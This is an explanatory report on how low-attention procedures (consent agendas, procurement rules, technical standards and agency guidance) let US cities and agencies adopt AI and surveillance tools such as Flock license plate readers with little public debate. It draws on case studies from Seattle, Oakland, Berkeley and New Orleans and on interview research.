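# How consent agendas, procurement rules, technical standards and agency guidance shape AI policy with little public debate

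## What low-salience channels are

A low-salience channel is a lawful procedure that can settle public policy with little public attention. Governments use these channels for some decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), including decisions about software that recognizes faces, scores benefit claims or drives vehicles. City councils approve purchases on a consent agenda, a list of items that members pass in one vote without discussion unless someone asks to remove an item. Agencies acquire software through public procurement, the process by which governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Committees of specialists write technical standards, which are specifications that remain voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract relies on them. Agencies also publish guidance, which explains how they read the law or will use their powers, usually without going through the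 full procedure for making a binding rule.

Salience is the attention that the public and the press pay to an issue at a given time. Public deliberation is open discussion before a decision, in which officials give reasons and hear objections. A policy is a decision by a public body that sets how it will treat a whole class of people or cases. Buying software that every detective in a department will use can be a policy, but one detective's choice to question a suspect is not.

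### The two public routes

When a legislature passes a statute, the public has several chances to notice. A member introduces a bill, a committee hears testimony, other members propose amendments, and the chamber votes, often with each member's name on the record. Many bills skip some of these steps, so the process allows for deliberation but doesn't guarantee it. City councils use a shorter version for ordinances. On May 14, 2020, for example, the city council of Savannah, Georgia, held a public hearing on correcting a clerical error in the zoning of a single property, according to its *Action Meeting Minutes* (2020).

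Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the ordinary way for US federal agencies to make rules with the force of law. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (1946), available from the National Archives, sets out the steps. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating its legal authority and either the proposed rule or the issues involved. Anyone interested may then submit data, views or arguments. The agency must consider them and publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. According to the Office of the Federal Register, it must also respond to the comments in the final rule. A new rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The Act sets no minimum comment period. According to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, an executive order recommends at least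 60 days.

Section 553 does not cover matters relating to grants, benefits or contracts, and its notice requirement does not apply to interpretive rules or general statements of policy. A federal agency can therefore buy a fraud-scoring system, or announce how it interprets an old statute for driverless cars, without notice and comment unless another law requires it. The Act does not cover cities and states, which follow their own rules.

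### The four channels compared

The comparison below takes US practice as its reference, and details vary from one city or agency to the next.

| Channel | Who decides | Notice the law requires | Who usually takes part | Legal force | How it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent agenda | The elected council, in one vote | A public agenda before the meeting (72 hours in California) | Council members and city staff; residents seldom | The same as any other council vote | A later council vote, subject to contracts already in force |
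| Public procurement | Purchasing officers and department heads; the council for larger sums | A public call for bids above a cost threshold, often nothing below it | The buying department and vendors | A contract that binds government and supplier | Cancellation, non-renewal, or a losing bidder's challenge |
| Technical standards | Committees of a standards body | Little; mostly the body's own rules on drafts and comments | Company engineers and consultants, some officials and academics | Voluntary until a law, regulator or contract relies on it | Revision by the committee, or a government's choice to stop relying on it |
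| Agency guidance | Agency heads or their staff | Usually none in advance; publication afterwards | Agency lawyers and the firms they regulate | Policy statements do not bind; lawyers disagree about interpretive rules | Withdrawal by the agency, an act of Congress, or sometimes a court ruling |

The public notice for a consent item can tell residents very little. California's open-meeting law, the Brown Act, requires a brief description of each agenda item, which generally need not exceed 20 words (San Bernardino County, 2026). Councils also decide for themselves which items are routine. Oakland City Council keeps items with a high level of public interest or controversy off its consent list, and one of its own committees makes that judgment. This salience test is somewhat circular, because putting a little-known item on the consent list makes it less likely that people will hear of it.

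A document's formal legal force can also be a misleading guide to its influence. Guidance is weaker than a rule, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), some commentators think firms feel pressure to follow it even when the agency does not mean to bind them. Others have gathered evidence that agencies do not use guidance to escape scrutiny. Standards can gain force in a similar way. In the European Union, a product that follows a harmonized standard, one written at the European Commission's request, is legally presumed to meet the law.

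### Culpepper's argument

The best-known account of why public attention matters is political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). It compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands treat hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers bring layoffs and reorganizations, yet the public rarely follows the rules that govern them. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often over substantial political opposition.

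Culpepper's book defines salience as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Quiet politics*, 2011, a detailed blog account of the argument). In Culpepper's explanation, voters can follow only a few issues at once. Politicians have strong reasons to respond to opinion on those issues and little to gain from the rest, so parties and legislatures mostly leave the rest alone. Decisions on them then move to informal settings such as working groups and expert committees. Organized business has two advantages in these settings: a strong lobbying operation and the deference of legislators and reporters to managers' expertise. Its opponents have nothing comparable unless voters take a sustained interest, which they rarely do on technical matters. Regular attendance matters as much as knowledge, and a large firm can pay someone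 to attend every meeting for years.

One of Culpepper's examples is the Dutch Peters Committee of 1997, chaired by a former chief executive. It included representatives of pension funds, the Amsterdam stock exchange and companies that issue securities, but none from the trade unions. The committee produced forty recommendations for a voluntary code of corporate governance, and Dutch companies essentially ignored them. Finance scholars treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but in Culpepper's reading the managers' highest priority was to keep their defenses against hostile takeovers, and they kept them.

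In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The book's main case of an issue that became prominent is executive pay. In Switzerland, the collapse of the airline Swissair in 2001 drew attention to what managers earned even when they failed. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) reports that in March 2013, 67.9% of Swiss voters backed an initiative on executive pay that business had opposed. In the United States, Mark A. Smith studied well over two thousand issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to the policy journal American Affairs. However, the issues on which all of American business will campaign together are often prominent, so the study is better evidence about prominent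 issues than about quiet ones.

Morgan and Ibsen object that salience is a matter of degree and not a fixed property of a subject, since scandals, crises and campaigners can raise it, though they think this is relatively unlikely for some technical standards. Business also wins some highly public fights, as when German banks secured looser EU capital requirements by persuading other companies and unions that credit for smaller firms was at stake. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepts that strong Danish unions have also used quiet settings to their advantage. A more cautious version of the argument would be that quiet procedures favor whichever group is organized enough to keep taking part.

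Applying this to AI takes some care, because Culpepper studied national rules over which business associations fought as a bloc, whereas a city's software contract usually involves one vendor. AI is also a prominent public issue at present. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats democratic accountability over AI as a central issue of the 2026 US elections. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026), and Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists working on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles. But some decisions about AI get much less attention than others. A voter with firm views on data centers may never learn that the county has renewed its contract for license plate readers, the cameras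 that record passing vehicles and make them searchable.

### Secrecy, illegality and delegation

Low salience is different from secrecy. In California, the public can read a council's consent item in advance and speak about it at the meeting, or earlier in committee. The council must also report how each member voted, according to CALBHBC's *The Brown Act*, a guide for the state's local behavioral health boards. The Act also allows councils to discuss some matters in closed session, and the public agenda may then reveal almost nothing. For a session on a threat to public facilities, a council need only list the agency it is consulting and the official's title.

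Low salience is also different from illegality. With a few exceptions, such as emergencies, a California council breaks the law if it votes on an item missing from its posted agenda. If the item is on the agenda but nobody reads it, the vote is still valid.

Ordinary delegation is harder to distinguish from low-salience channels, because agencies and purchasing officers nearly always act under powers a legislature gave them. In 1966 Congress directed the federal government to set safety standards for motor vehicles, and officials have since written those standards largely through notice and comment. Congress made the basic choice in a public statute, and the agency has to answer objections to the details. Delegation becomes a low-salience channel when officials use a general power, such as the power to buy equipment, to settle a question the legislature never took up, and outsiders have no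 opportunity to object.

### Which decisions are consequential

Most decisions made through these channels are routine, and debating them would help no one. A decision is consequential if it changes who is subject to a system, who bears its errors, or which systems are allowed. Adding driver's license photographs to a police face database makes more people subject to its searches. If an agency stops a benefit payment as soon as software flags it, instead of after a caseworker's check, the claimant bears more of the software's errors. A state that accepts a manufacturer's own safety certificate for a driverless car changes which systems are allowed.

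Price is not part of the test, although purchasing rules rely on it heavily. In May 2020, Savannah's consent agenda included a $49,000 contract renewal for "Agency Management Software", alongside items for roll-off containers and motor drive maintenance. The council approved the renewal unanimously in a separate vote. The entry listed only the vendor, the price and those three words, so a resident reading it could not have told whether the renewal was consequential.

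### An invented case: a $40,000 face-matching tool

Suppose the police in a California city want facial recognition software that compares a still from a shop camera with 200,000 booking photographs and returns likely names. The software costs $40,000 a year. The city has no surveillance ordinance, which would require public notice and a council vote before the police acquire such a tool.

The technical standard comes first, by some years. Most members of the committee that writes it work for companies that sell or test biometric software. The committee defines a method for measuring accuracy and chooses a single average error rate as the figure to report. An average of 1 false match in 1,000 searches can mean 4 in 1,000 for a tenth of the people searched and about 0.7 in 1,000 for everyone else. By choosing an average, the committee has affected who bears the errors, probably without discussing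 it in those terms.

Then the state attorney general publishes guidance that interprets the state's privacy law as permitting searches of booking photographs without a warrant. The guidance, issued without first taking comments, advises officers to treat a match as a lead and not as grounds for arrest. It does not bind the city, but the city's lawyer treats it as settling whether the tool is allowed.

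The department then buys the software. This city requires a council vote on contracts above $25,000 but competitive bids only above $50,000, so the department can pick its vendor without a competition if the contract is $50,000 or less. The purchasing officer asks for proof that the software passed the committee's accuracy test and accepts the vendor's usual terms, which cap its liability at the fees paid. If a false match puts someone in jail for two nights, the vendor will owe very little, and the city or the person arrested will bear the rest of the cost.

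The contract still has to go to the council because its price is above $25,000. On Friday the clerk posts the agenda for Tuesday's meeting. The consent list includes this line among thirty others: "Approve agreement for investigative software, police department, not to exceed $40,000 annually." The description is well under 20 words and doesn't mention faces. Any council member could have the item removed from the list, but nobody asks, and the whole list passes in under a minute.

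All of this is lawful, and a persistent resident could have found every document. But no one with the power to refuse ever considered whether the city's police should use facial recognition at all. A resident who learns of the tool after a wrongful arrest can press the council to cancel the contract, but the guidance and the standard would remain in place, and the next town could buy the same software on the same terms.

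## Consent agendas and council votes without discussion

When council members approve a consent agenda, they vote on documents that city staff prepared days or weeks earlier. A department that wants to buy something writes the council a report with a recommendation, some background and the cost. In *Approve the updated Agreement*, Michael Landon (2024), a deputy police chief in Fresno, California, asked the council for up to $1,498,690.41 over three years for license plate readers, cameras and software from Flock Safety, which sells networked plate readers to police. The report has headings for environmental findings, local preference and fiscal impact, but none for privacy. It doesn't state the number of cameras, how long police would keep the data or which other agencies could search it.

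Usually the city manager or clerk then decides whether the item goes on the consent list or on the regular agenda, where members take items one at a time. They rely on the department's view of how routine the item is. The written criteria tend to be short. The Town of Flower Mound, near Dallas, reserves its consent list for "non-controversial" or "housekeeping" items, according to its May 2023 agenda.

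The clerk then publishes the agenda by the legal deadline, which in California is 72 hours before a regular meeting. Open-meeting law requires notice and public access, but it does not require members to discuss an item or read the staff report.

Before the vote, a member can pull an item, which moves it to the regular agenda for separate discussion, and the council then votes on the rest of the list. In Flower Mound, any one council member can have an item pulled. Some councils also let residents ask, but Flower Mound's agenda gives the power only to members, so a resident there has to persuade one of them. Reopening a subject after the vote is harder, because a Flower Mound member needs a consensus of the council to add an item to a future agenda.

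Councils need something like a consent agenda to get through routine business. The May 2023 list in Flower Mound included the minutes of two earlier meetings, $51,171 for extra storage servers for police evidence and an appointment to the board of a water district. Another Flower Mound agenda listed 25 replacement defibrillators and $113,878 of gym equipment. Discussing thirty such items for five minutes each would take two and a half hours, leaving members less time for a zoning dispute or the budget.

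### Four plate reader contracts that councils pulled

The same May 2023 consent list in Flower Mound originally included an agreement with Flock. The police wanted to try license plate readers at five locations for 60 days, at no cost, before asking for money in the next budget.

Staff in at least three other cities also put Flock contracts on their consent agendas, but the councils discussed them separately. Local reporters did not name who pulled the item in any of the four cases.

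| City | Cost | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower Mound, Texas (May 2023) | Free for 60 days | Plate readers at 5 locations | Council postponed the decision |
| Brentwood, California (March 2025) | $240,000 over two years | 32 plate readers, 3 video cameras | Approved 5–0 |
| Marshalltown, Iowa (February 2026) | $190,000 a year | 26 plate readers added to 32, plus 12 video cameras | Approved 6–1 |
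| Palm Springs, California (2025 or later) | $280,000 | Analysis software for existing cameras | Approved unanimously, with a request to clarify the contract |

In Flower Mound, assistant police chief Wendell Mitchell told the council that the license plate readers identify the plate and not the driver, and that images are deleted after 30 days, according to the local newspaper Community Impact. The department had been considering the readers since 2014. Council members asked about privacy, security, the retention period and what the town's own policy would say. They tabled the agreement until police could tell them more.

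The dispute in Brentwood was partly over using the consent agenda. Contra Costa News' *Brentwood Agrees to Add 32 Flock License Plate Reader Cameras* quotes council member Jovita Mendoza calling it "inappropriate to sneak it into consent" and saying that a quarter-million-dollar purchase belonged in the budget process. Police chief Tim Herbert replied that he had not expected much of an issue because the city already had plate readers and was expanding the program with a different company. Mendoza answered that the new system was more intrusive.

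Mendoza voted for the contract but made the stronger argument. The contract replaced 19 readers and added 13, and staff had placed them at nearly every exit from the city so they could record most vehicles leaving. Flock's software also lets officers search by color, make, roof rack or bumper sticker without knowing the plate. More drivers would be subject to the system, and police could do more with each record. Herbert's description was accurate about the budget, which is probably why a change like this looks routine to the people who draw up the agenda.

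In Marshalltown most of the pressure came from residents. According to the Times-Republican's *Council authorizes Flock contract after pulling item from consent agenda*, Layne Pieri asked the council to end the contract under a clause that let it withdraw funding on 30 days' notice. Pieri accepted that the cameras had produced leads for the police but objected that federal immigration officers might get the data without the city knowing. She cited Mountain View, California, where someone had turned on a nationwide search setting without the police department's knowledge. Councilor Gary Thompson answered that anyone who leaves home is in the public eye. Police chief Chris Jones said that officers must tie each use to a case or a call for service, and that immigration authorities had made no inquiries. Jones's assurance concerned the department's own officers, whom Pieri said she trusted, while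 her worry was about the network they were connected to.

Palm Springs is the only one of the four cities where discussion led the council to ask for a contract change. The city had bought 15 plate readers in October 2023 and voted in December 2024 to put Flock cameras at 52 intersections, according to The Palm Springs Post's *After assurances from city's police chief, council approves agreement*. The new item was Flock Nova, software that combines the city's camera data with criminal-justice records and open sources to identify suspects. Police chief Andy Mills called it "an operating system, not additional surveillance." Mayor pro tem Naomi Soto had found a clause giving Flock a royalty-free license to use the city's data, and wanted the contract to refer explicitly to the city's existing privacy restrictions. The city attorney said those restrictions applied anyway. The council approved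 the purchase and asked for clearer wording.

The dispute continued after that vote. In August 2026 the police opened their surveillance center to visitors. They were sharing data with 25 California agencies and had ended two other sharing agreements, one because data had gone outside the state and the other because they feared that federal agents could get access (NBC Palm Springs, 2026, *Inside Palm Springs’ Real-Time Surveillance Center*). Later that month the department created a five-member oversight board that includes critics of police surveillance, but it did not publicly identify the members (Avila, 2026, *Palm Springs Police create citizen oversight board for Flock cameras*). Meanwhile, the council asked the police for a public account of how they used the cameras and what safeguards they had (Talkington, 2026, *Palm Springs officials ask to revisit Flock camera policy amid public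 pushback*). At a meeting on October 14, three years after the city's first purchase, police defended the program by citing arrests and recovered vehicles, and residents told the council that the benefits did not outweigh the risks (Rode, 2026, *Palm Springs police defend Flock camera program as residents raise privacy concerns*). A $4.5 million state grant runs until December 2027.

### Items that nobody pulled

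These four cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, because reporters cover disputes. A contract that passes with the rest of the consent agenda may appear only in the agenda and minutes, or in a short item in a local paper.

The local press covered two examples in Texas. On January 21, 2025, the McKinney council unanimously approved a consent-agenda resolution that let the city put Flock cameras on state-owned land beside roads, according to Community Impact's *McKinney to implement citywide license plate camera system* (2025). City officials had an agreement with Flock for 13 cameras and a purchase order of nearly $50,000. The council's vote concerned whose land the cameras would stand on. In October 2025, the Frisco council unanimously approved a similar agreement with the state transportation department on its consent agenda, according to Community Impact's *Frisco expands license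 plate camera network to state intersections* (2025). The agreement extended a $434,150 contract from 2024. The city had not yet decided exactly where the cameras would go, so residents could not have learned the locations from the agenda.

A council can also approve a surveillance contract as part of a much larger item. Fresno's council first authorized its Flock contract in December 2023, when it accepted a $23.7 million state grant to fight retail and vehicle theft. It voted on the contract separately two months later only because staff had forgotten to update the insurance and indemnity terms.

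Grants come up repeatedly in these cases. Landon told Fresno's council that the contract would have no net impact on the general fund, and a state grant covered Frisco's cameras and their installation. Councils usually scrutinize a purchase because it means giving something else up, and that reason mostly disappears when outside money pays for the equipment.

### Crump's case studies

Catherine Crump, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016) that federal grants let police acquire surveillance equipment without elected officials understanding or debating it. She studied Seattle, Oakland and San Diego, where a regional agency introduced facial recognition. One Department of Homeland Security program for cities at high risk of terrorism awarded $8.4 billion between 2003 and 2014, and a program for ports has given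 out nearly $2.9 billion since 2002. None of the rules for the grants she studied required police to involve local elected officials.

Crump chose the three places because each had enough of a record to study. In each, journalists or a nonprofit had already exposed an acquisition, and press coverage or public records showed how people responded. Crump states that cases selected this way cannot support causal claims. They can show how a decision gets past a council, but not how often that happens. The systems in Seattle and Oakland also mainly collected and combined data, and did little of the automated recognition that plate readers do. The cases are useful here for the detail Crump recovered from recordings of meetings.

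### Seattle's drone and camera network

In 2008 Seattle's council authorized the police chief to accept about $3.6 million in federal anti-terrorism money. The stated purpose was training for first responders, and the ordinance did not mention drones. In 2010 the police used about $82,500 of the grant to buy a drone. It weighed just over two pounds, could fly for about ten minutes and was too loud to use in secret.

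Seattle council members learned from the press in 2012 that their police department had drones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued the Federal Aviation Administration for records of drone flights, and the Seattle police were on the resulting list of authorized users. "We didn't even know we owned drones," council member Nick Licata recalled, until someone told members they had approved the purchase.

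On May 2, 2012, the council's public safety committee questioned the police about the drone. Its chair, Bruce Harrell, asked the department to "have more of a dialogue with the council." About twenty minutes later, police officials presented another federal grant, of nearly $5 million, for a wireless mesh network. The network would carry video from thirty new cameras and connect emergency responders if the phone network failed. The officials said the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline. The full council unanimously accepted the money within days.

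The police also put cameras in downtown areas where many people lived and there was no port to protect, which the officials had not mentioned. Harrell, usually an ally of the department, complained that the council should not have to play "a twenty questions game" to find out such things. In 2013 reporters found that the network could also track the location of anyone carrying a wi-fi device.

The local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union would have accepted a drone with rules on its use, and the police offered to write some. Other residents wanted the drone gone, pointing out that the department could change its own policy at any time. The mayor ended the program in February 2013, a day after a heated hearing on a law to limit the drone's use. The mayor also kept the mesh network switched off, and a successor said in 2014 that it might never operate. Seattle gave the drone to Los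 Angeles, where public opposition kept it from being flown. Seattle's council responded to the controversy in 2013 by passing the country's first surveillance ordinance. Crump thinks the secrecy may have lost the city some useful programs, since residents were by then too angry to judge them on their merits.

### Oakland's Domain Awareness Center

Oakland's staff were much more open. In June 2009, before applying for a federal port security grant, they sent the council a memo about a proposed Domain Awareness Center. The center would combine existing systems without collecting new data, so that an officer watching a camera feed could check in the same program which cars had recently driven past. Staff wrote that the project would focus initially on the port, utilities and roads, and would "ultimately establish a citywide system."

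In July 2010 staff asked the public safety committee for permission to accept $2.9 million. No member asked a question, no resident asked to speak, and the committee approved the request unanimously in less than two minutes. A week later it went to the full council as one of 65 items on the consent calendar. Again nobody commented, and the press did not cover it.

Staff spent about three years building the center and returned in July 2013 to ask for up to $2 million more. This time council member Dan Kalb asked in committee whether all the cameras were on port property. Renee Domingo, the city's emergency manager, said the center would also connect any cameras the city already had. When Kalb asked whether those were near the port and not, say, four miles away, Domingo did not answer directly. The committee still approved the money unanimously.

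Some residents had noticed the exchange. When the item came up on the council's consent calendar a week later, about a dozen people spoke against it, and the council put off the vote. Two weeks after that, fifty spoke against it. The council accepted the money but told staff to write a privacy policy, which they still had not done by the following January. Activists meanwhile discovered that the city had hired its contractor in breach of a local ban on business with companies involved in nuclear weapons work. Staff had to return to the council several times to replace the firm, and opponents used each meeting to press their case.

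In March 2014, 149 people asked to speak. Perhaps a third of the speakers said they were Muslim and connected the center to the surveillance of Muslims since September 11, 2001. A closely divided council limited the center to the port and disconnected 40 traffic cameras. It also set up a task force of residents to write the privacy policy. The task force met 18 times in its first six months, in public and with city staff, and the council unanimously adopted the task force's policy in June 2015. In January 2016 the council created a permanent privacy commission.

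### What separates the two cases

Seattle's council voted without full information. Members could not have objected to a drone in 2008 because nobody had mentioned one, and in 2012 they received an accurate but incomplete description of the cameras. A rule requiring police to disclose what they plan to buy and where they plan to use it would have addressed both problems.

The same rule would have changed little in Oakland in 2010, because staff had told the council before applying for the money and had then presented the plan at an open hearing. A public memo used the words "citywide system" four years before anyone objected to them. Crump concludes that disclosure rules like Seattle's may not produce real oversight on their own, because council members have many other matters to handle and little time to become experts in surveillance technology.

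Oakland's openness had limits. In the summer of 2013 Domingo told the council that the city had four or five traffic cameras, but by January the center was connected to forty. Crump could not determine whether one of the figures was wrong or the city had installed more cameras in the meantime.

The consent calendar was not the main reason the 2010 vote went unnoticed, either. The committee had already considered the item separately and asked no questions. In 2013 the item was on the consent calendar again, and it drew a dozen speakers. The most obvious change in between was that newspapers had begun publishing Edward Snowden's documents on National Security Agency surveillance, weeks before the 2013 vote. Crump thinks this probably hurt the center, although the center had no connection to the agency's programs. Kalb's questions also gave residents something specific to react to.

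The residents who then wrote the policy kept coming to the meetings, an advantage that Culpepper finds business usually has. Crump doubts that many cities could copy the arrangement, because few have Oakland's tradition of activism or as many people willing to spend their evenings and weekends in city meetings.

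## Procurement rules

The Brentwood and Marshalltown plate reader contracts cost enough to need a council vote, which gave someone the chance to pull them from the consent agenda. Many AI tools cost far less and never reach an agenda. A city's purchasing rules determine which purchases do, and officials wrote most of those rules long ago for goods such as school buses and office supplies.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is the first interview study of how US cities apply these rules to AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees in seven cities, most of them in technology departments, and read the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies. All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, for jobs ranging from detecting gunshots to routing school buses, and five had no capacity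 to build their own. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and ten of the 19 people worked in cities of more than 500,000, so the study is less informative about small towns.

### The six steps of a full purchase

A full purchase begins with planning, when a department defines the problem and sets a budget. The city then publishes a request for proposals, which describes what it needs and invites suppliers to bid. Staff score the bids and choose a winner, and the city negotiates a contract with that supplier. In some cities the council must approve the contract at a public meeting. The department then tests the system and trains staff before putting it into use. Finally, someone monitors whether the system works and whether the supplier keeps to the contract.

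Johnson and colleagues found that employees often avoid this process because it can take months. They described three main ways around it.

| Step | Purchase under a cost threshold | Donated or free tool | Cooperative purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | One employee or department decides | One employee or department decides, sometimes at the donor's suggestion | The department decides |
| Request for proposals | Skipped | Skipped | Another government has already issued one |
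| Scoring rival bids | Skipped | Skipped | Another government has done it, for its own needs |
| Contract | Usually the supplier's standard terms | The supplier's terms or a gift agreement | Often the other government's contract, unchanged |
| Putting the system into use | Department alone | Department alone | Department, sometimes with purchasing staff |
| Monitoring | Other officials may not know the tool exists | Other officials may not know the tool exists | Department, with whatever rights the contract gives it |

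### Why price is a poor guide to risk

City employees can often use a city purchasing card for anything that costs too little to require competitive bids or a council vote. "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards," one chief data officer told Johnson and colleagues. A long-serving technology buyer said the vast majority of the software their department acquired cost too little to need a request for proposals. An IT director in a large city said finance staff could trace such purchases afterwards, but no central office saw them beforehand.

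For most goods this is sensible. The main risks in buying office chairs are overpaying and favoring a friend, and both grow with the price. A months-long competition for a $300 subscription would cost far more than it could save.

The harm AI can do depends on what the software does and how many people it affects. Suppose a caseworker pays $30 a month for a tool that summarizes benefit files, and uses it on 40 files a week for 50 weeks. The tool costs $360 a year and handles 2,000 files. If 2% of its summaries leave out something important, 40 claimants may be harmed. A $360,000 order for snow plows would go through all six steps, although it doesn't affect anyone's benefits. Falling software prices make the problem worse because more tools drop below the fixed limit.

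Price-based rules also miss changes to software that a city already has. City employees said suppliers had added AI features under existing contracts, sometimes with no way to refuse them. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. Other cities could not switch off the new features in office software they depended on.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal procurement process. They base this on interviews with employees rather than a count of purchases, which would be difficult to make. One interviewee believed that their city "has never purchased anything AI related", while colleagues in the same city said it had.

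### New Orleans: a gift that needed no council vote

In the best-known gift of this kind, the data-analysis company Palantir donated predictive policing software to the New Orleans police. The public learned in 2018 that the department had been using it (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, 2025). Because the city paid nothing, the agreement did not trigger the checks that apply to purchases, including debate and approval by the council.

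The original investigation, by Type Investigations (2018), found that key council members did not know about Palantir's relationship with New Orleans. Palantir had set it up as philanthropy through NOLA For Life, a program run by Mayor Mitch Landrieu, and the parties had extended it three times. According to the investigation, the agreement never went through public procurement because of its philanthropic status and the city's "strong mayor" system, which gives the mayor wide executive powers. A gift might have been harder to keep out of view in a city where the council has more control over the executive.

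A donated system still burdens the people subject to it, but the donation takes away councils' usual reason to ask questions, much as outside grants for plate readers did in Fresno and Frisco. New Orleans was an extreme case because the council had no agenda item to pull and residents had no contract vote to look up.

### Berkeley: another government's bidding, in public view

In cooperative purchasing, a city buys under a contract that another government or a consortium has already negotiated. Small buyers share the discounts of large ones and save months. One chief information officer interviewed by Johnson and colleagues said cities have strong incentives to use their state's contracts because the state buys cheaply and has already handled compliance. But the first buyer chose the supplier for its own needs, and later buyers often adopt its terms without changes.

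Berkeley, California, used this route for police cameras, but with an unusual amount of public review. Its surveillance ordinance requires a report and a use policy before the city acquires any new surveillance technology. This requirement depends on what the technology does, so it applies even if the technology is inexpensive or donated.

In September 2025 the Berkeley police asked the city council to approve a contract with Flock Safety for fixed video cameras. It would cost up to $310,000 over four years, with an option that could raise the total to $600,000. According to the City of Berkeley's *Contract* (2025), a competitively bid agreement through the purchasing consortium NASPO satisfied the city's bidding requirement. The council had already chosen Flock in March, after the first supplier had problems with power supply and site access, and had accepted the surveillance report in July.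 Staff called the contract "the final administrative step". But speakers at the September meeting raised the possibility that federal agencies would get access to the footage, and the council put off the vote.

The cameras came back in March 2026 as part of a larger package, described in the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026). Police now also wanted Flock drones, Flock's investigative software and a renewal of their 52 plate readers, all under one agreement costing up to $1,465,000 for the initial terms. Staff used a different consortium, Omnia, to meet the bidding requirement. Both times, they had chosen Flock before using a consortium's contract, so the earlier competition served mainly to make the choice lawful.

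The review had improved the terms. The September version gave Flock a permanent right to use anonymized data from the city to improve its products. In the March version, the city owned even the anonymized data, and Flock accepted financial penalties for unauthorized disclosure. Staff counted 23 public meetings on these technologies over more than three years, and wanted a decision by the end of March, when a 10% discount on the new products would expire.

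Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, a civilian oversight body, objected to putting the police department's plate readers, cameras, private video feeds and drones on a single platform from Flock. The board received the master agreement on the afternoon of March 10, two weeks before the scheduled vote, and could review it only briefly (Berkeley PAB, 2026). Staff argued that a single platform would mean one set of access logs and easier audits. They had compared Flock with several rivals and found that no other company could supply everything, but that finding depended on the decision to buy everything together.

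In March, public comment went on until the meeting ran out of time. On May 7, after 156 people had spoken, the council voted 8–1 not to go ahead with the full agreement, according to Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026). It voted 5–4 to extend the plate reader contract for 12 months, for up to $200,000, and to have the city manager begin competitive bidding for each part of the package and for integrating the parts. Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) reports that the full package probably had the five votes it needed in March. Council member Brent Blackaby, who had supported a version of it, said that weeks of hearing "real skepticism" about Flock had changed his approach. Shoshana O'Keefe, who was ready to approve everything, doubted that more time would win over opponents who she thought might never accept the technology.

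The 23 meetings had mostly been about how the police could use each tool. Suppliers had not yet competed for Berkeley's own business, and Igor Tregub, who voted against the extension, welcomed the bidding as the first full evaluation of the alternatives. A city can therefore review a technology thoroughly in public with little examination of its choice of supplier.

### AI reviews and shared contract terms

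Few cities have a process like Berkeley's for AI in general. Four of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied assessed AI like any other software, checking for cybersecurity, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. All seven had issued or planned rules on how employees should use chatbots, such as not entering private city data, but those rules don't cover how a tool comes into use.

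The other three cities had changed their purchasing. One method is to put questions and conditions about AI into requests for proposals and contracts. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that launched publicly in March 2024 with more than 150 member agencies, publishes templates for this purpose. They include a vendor agreement with standard terms for AI and a fact sheet on which the supplier describes its system. The coalition aims partly to pool bargaining power. Emily Royall, who co-chairs the coalition's procurement committee, argues in Planning Magazine's *The Powerful Tool Behind Your AI Buying Decisions* that no single city is a large enough customer to set standards for the market.

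Another method is an AI review, in which trained staff assess a proposed tool before anyone buys or uses it. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide based on the same interviews, describes two examples. Tempe, Arizona, has required a review of every AI acquisition since June 2023, and its chief diversity officer helped assess the risks of one police technology. In San José, California, the chief privacy officer leads the review of algorithmic systems. The coalition's handbook sorts tools by how severe the potential harm is and whether the people affected can opt out, which is a better way to sort them than by price. A grammar checker would pass quickly, while software that decides access to a public service would get a full review.

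These methods work when the reviewer can stop a purchase. One IT leader, whose council had adopted a policy requiring AI reviews, rejected a supplier that called basic facts about its model's performance "proprietary". Elsewhere, employees could criticize a purchase but not block it, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. Suppliers often refused to complete the coalition's fact sheet, report accuracy for different demographic groups, or say whether they would train their models on city data.

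A more basic limit of contract terms is that they have to be negotiated. An employee who subscribes with a purchasing card accepts the supplier's terms, and a city that joins a cooperative contract often accepts it unchanged. Johnson and colleagues point out that most efforts to reform AI procurement focus on the formal process, which most AI purchases avoid.

Several cities also review free and cheap tools. One employee told the researchers that "it doesn't matter [to us] if it's free or not". But reviewers depend on colleagues to submit a form before using a tool. One city sent staff an anonymous survey to find out what they were already using. Reviewers can also miss AI inside a service contract. Royall gives the example of a public works department that hires a planning firm, whose subcontractor uses AI to grade the condition of every street. The grades favor the wealthiest neighborhoods,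 and neither the department nor the firm can explain why.

An AI review also takes place inside the administration. It may catch a faulty tool, but residents usually learn nothing from it and cannot object. Eslami and colleagues recommend involving the public in high-risk purchases through advisory boards or comment periods. Many of the cities they interviewed were reluctant, citing legal risks, too few staff and the difficulty of explaining the technology.

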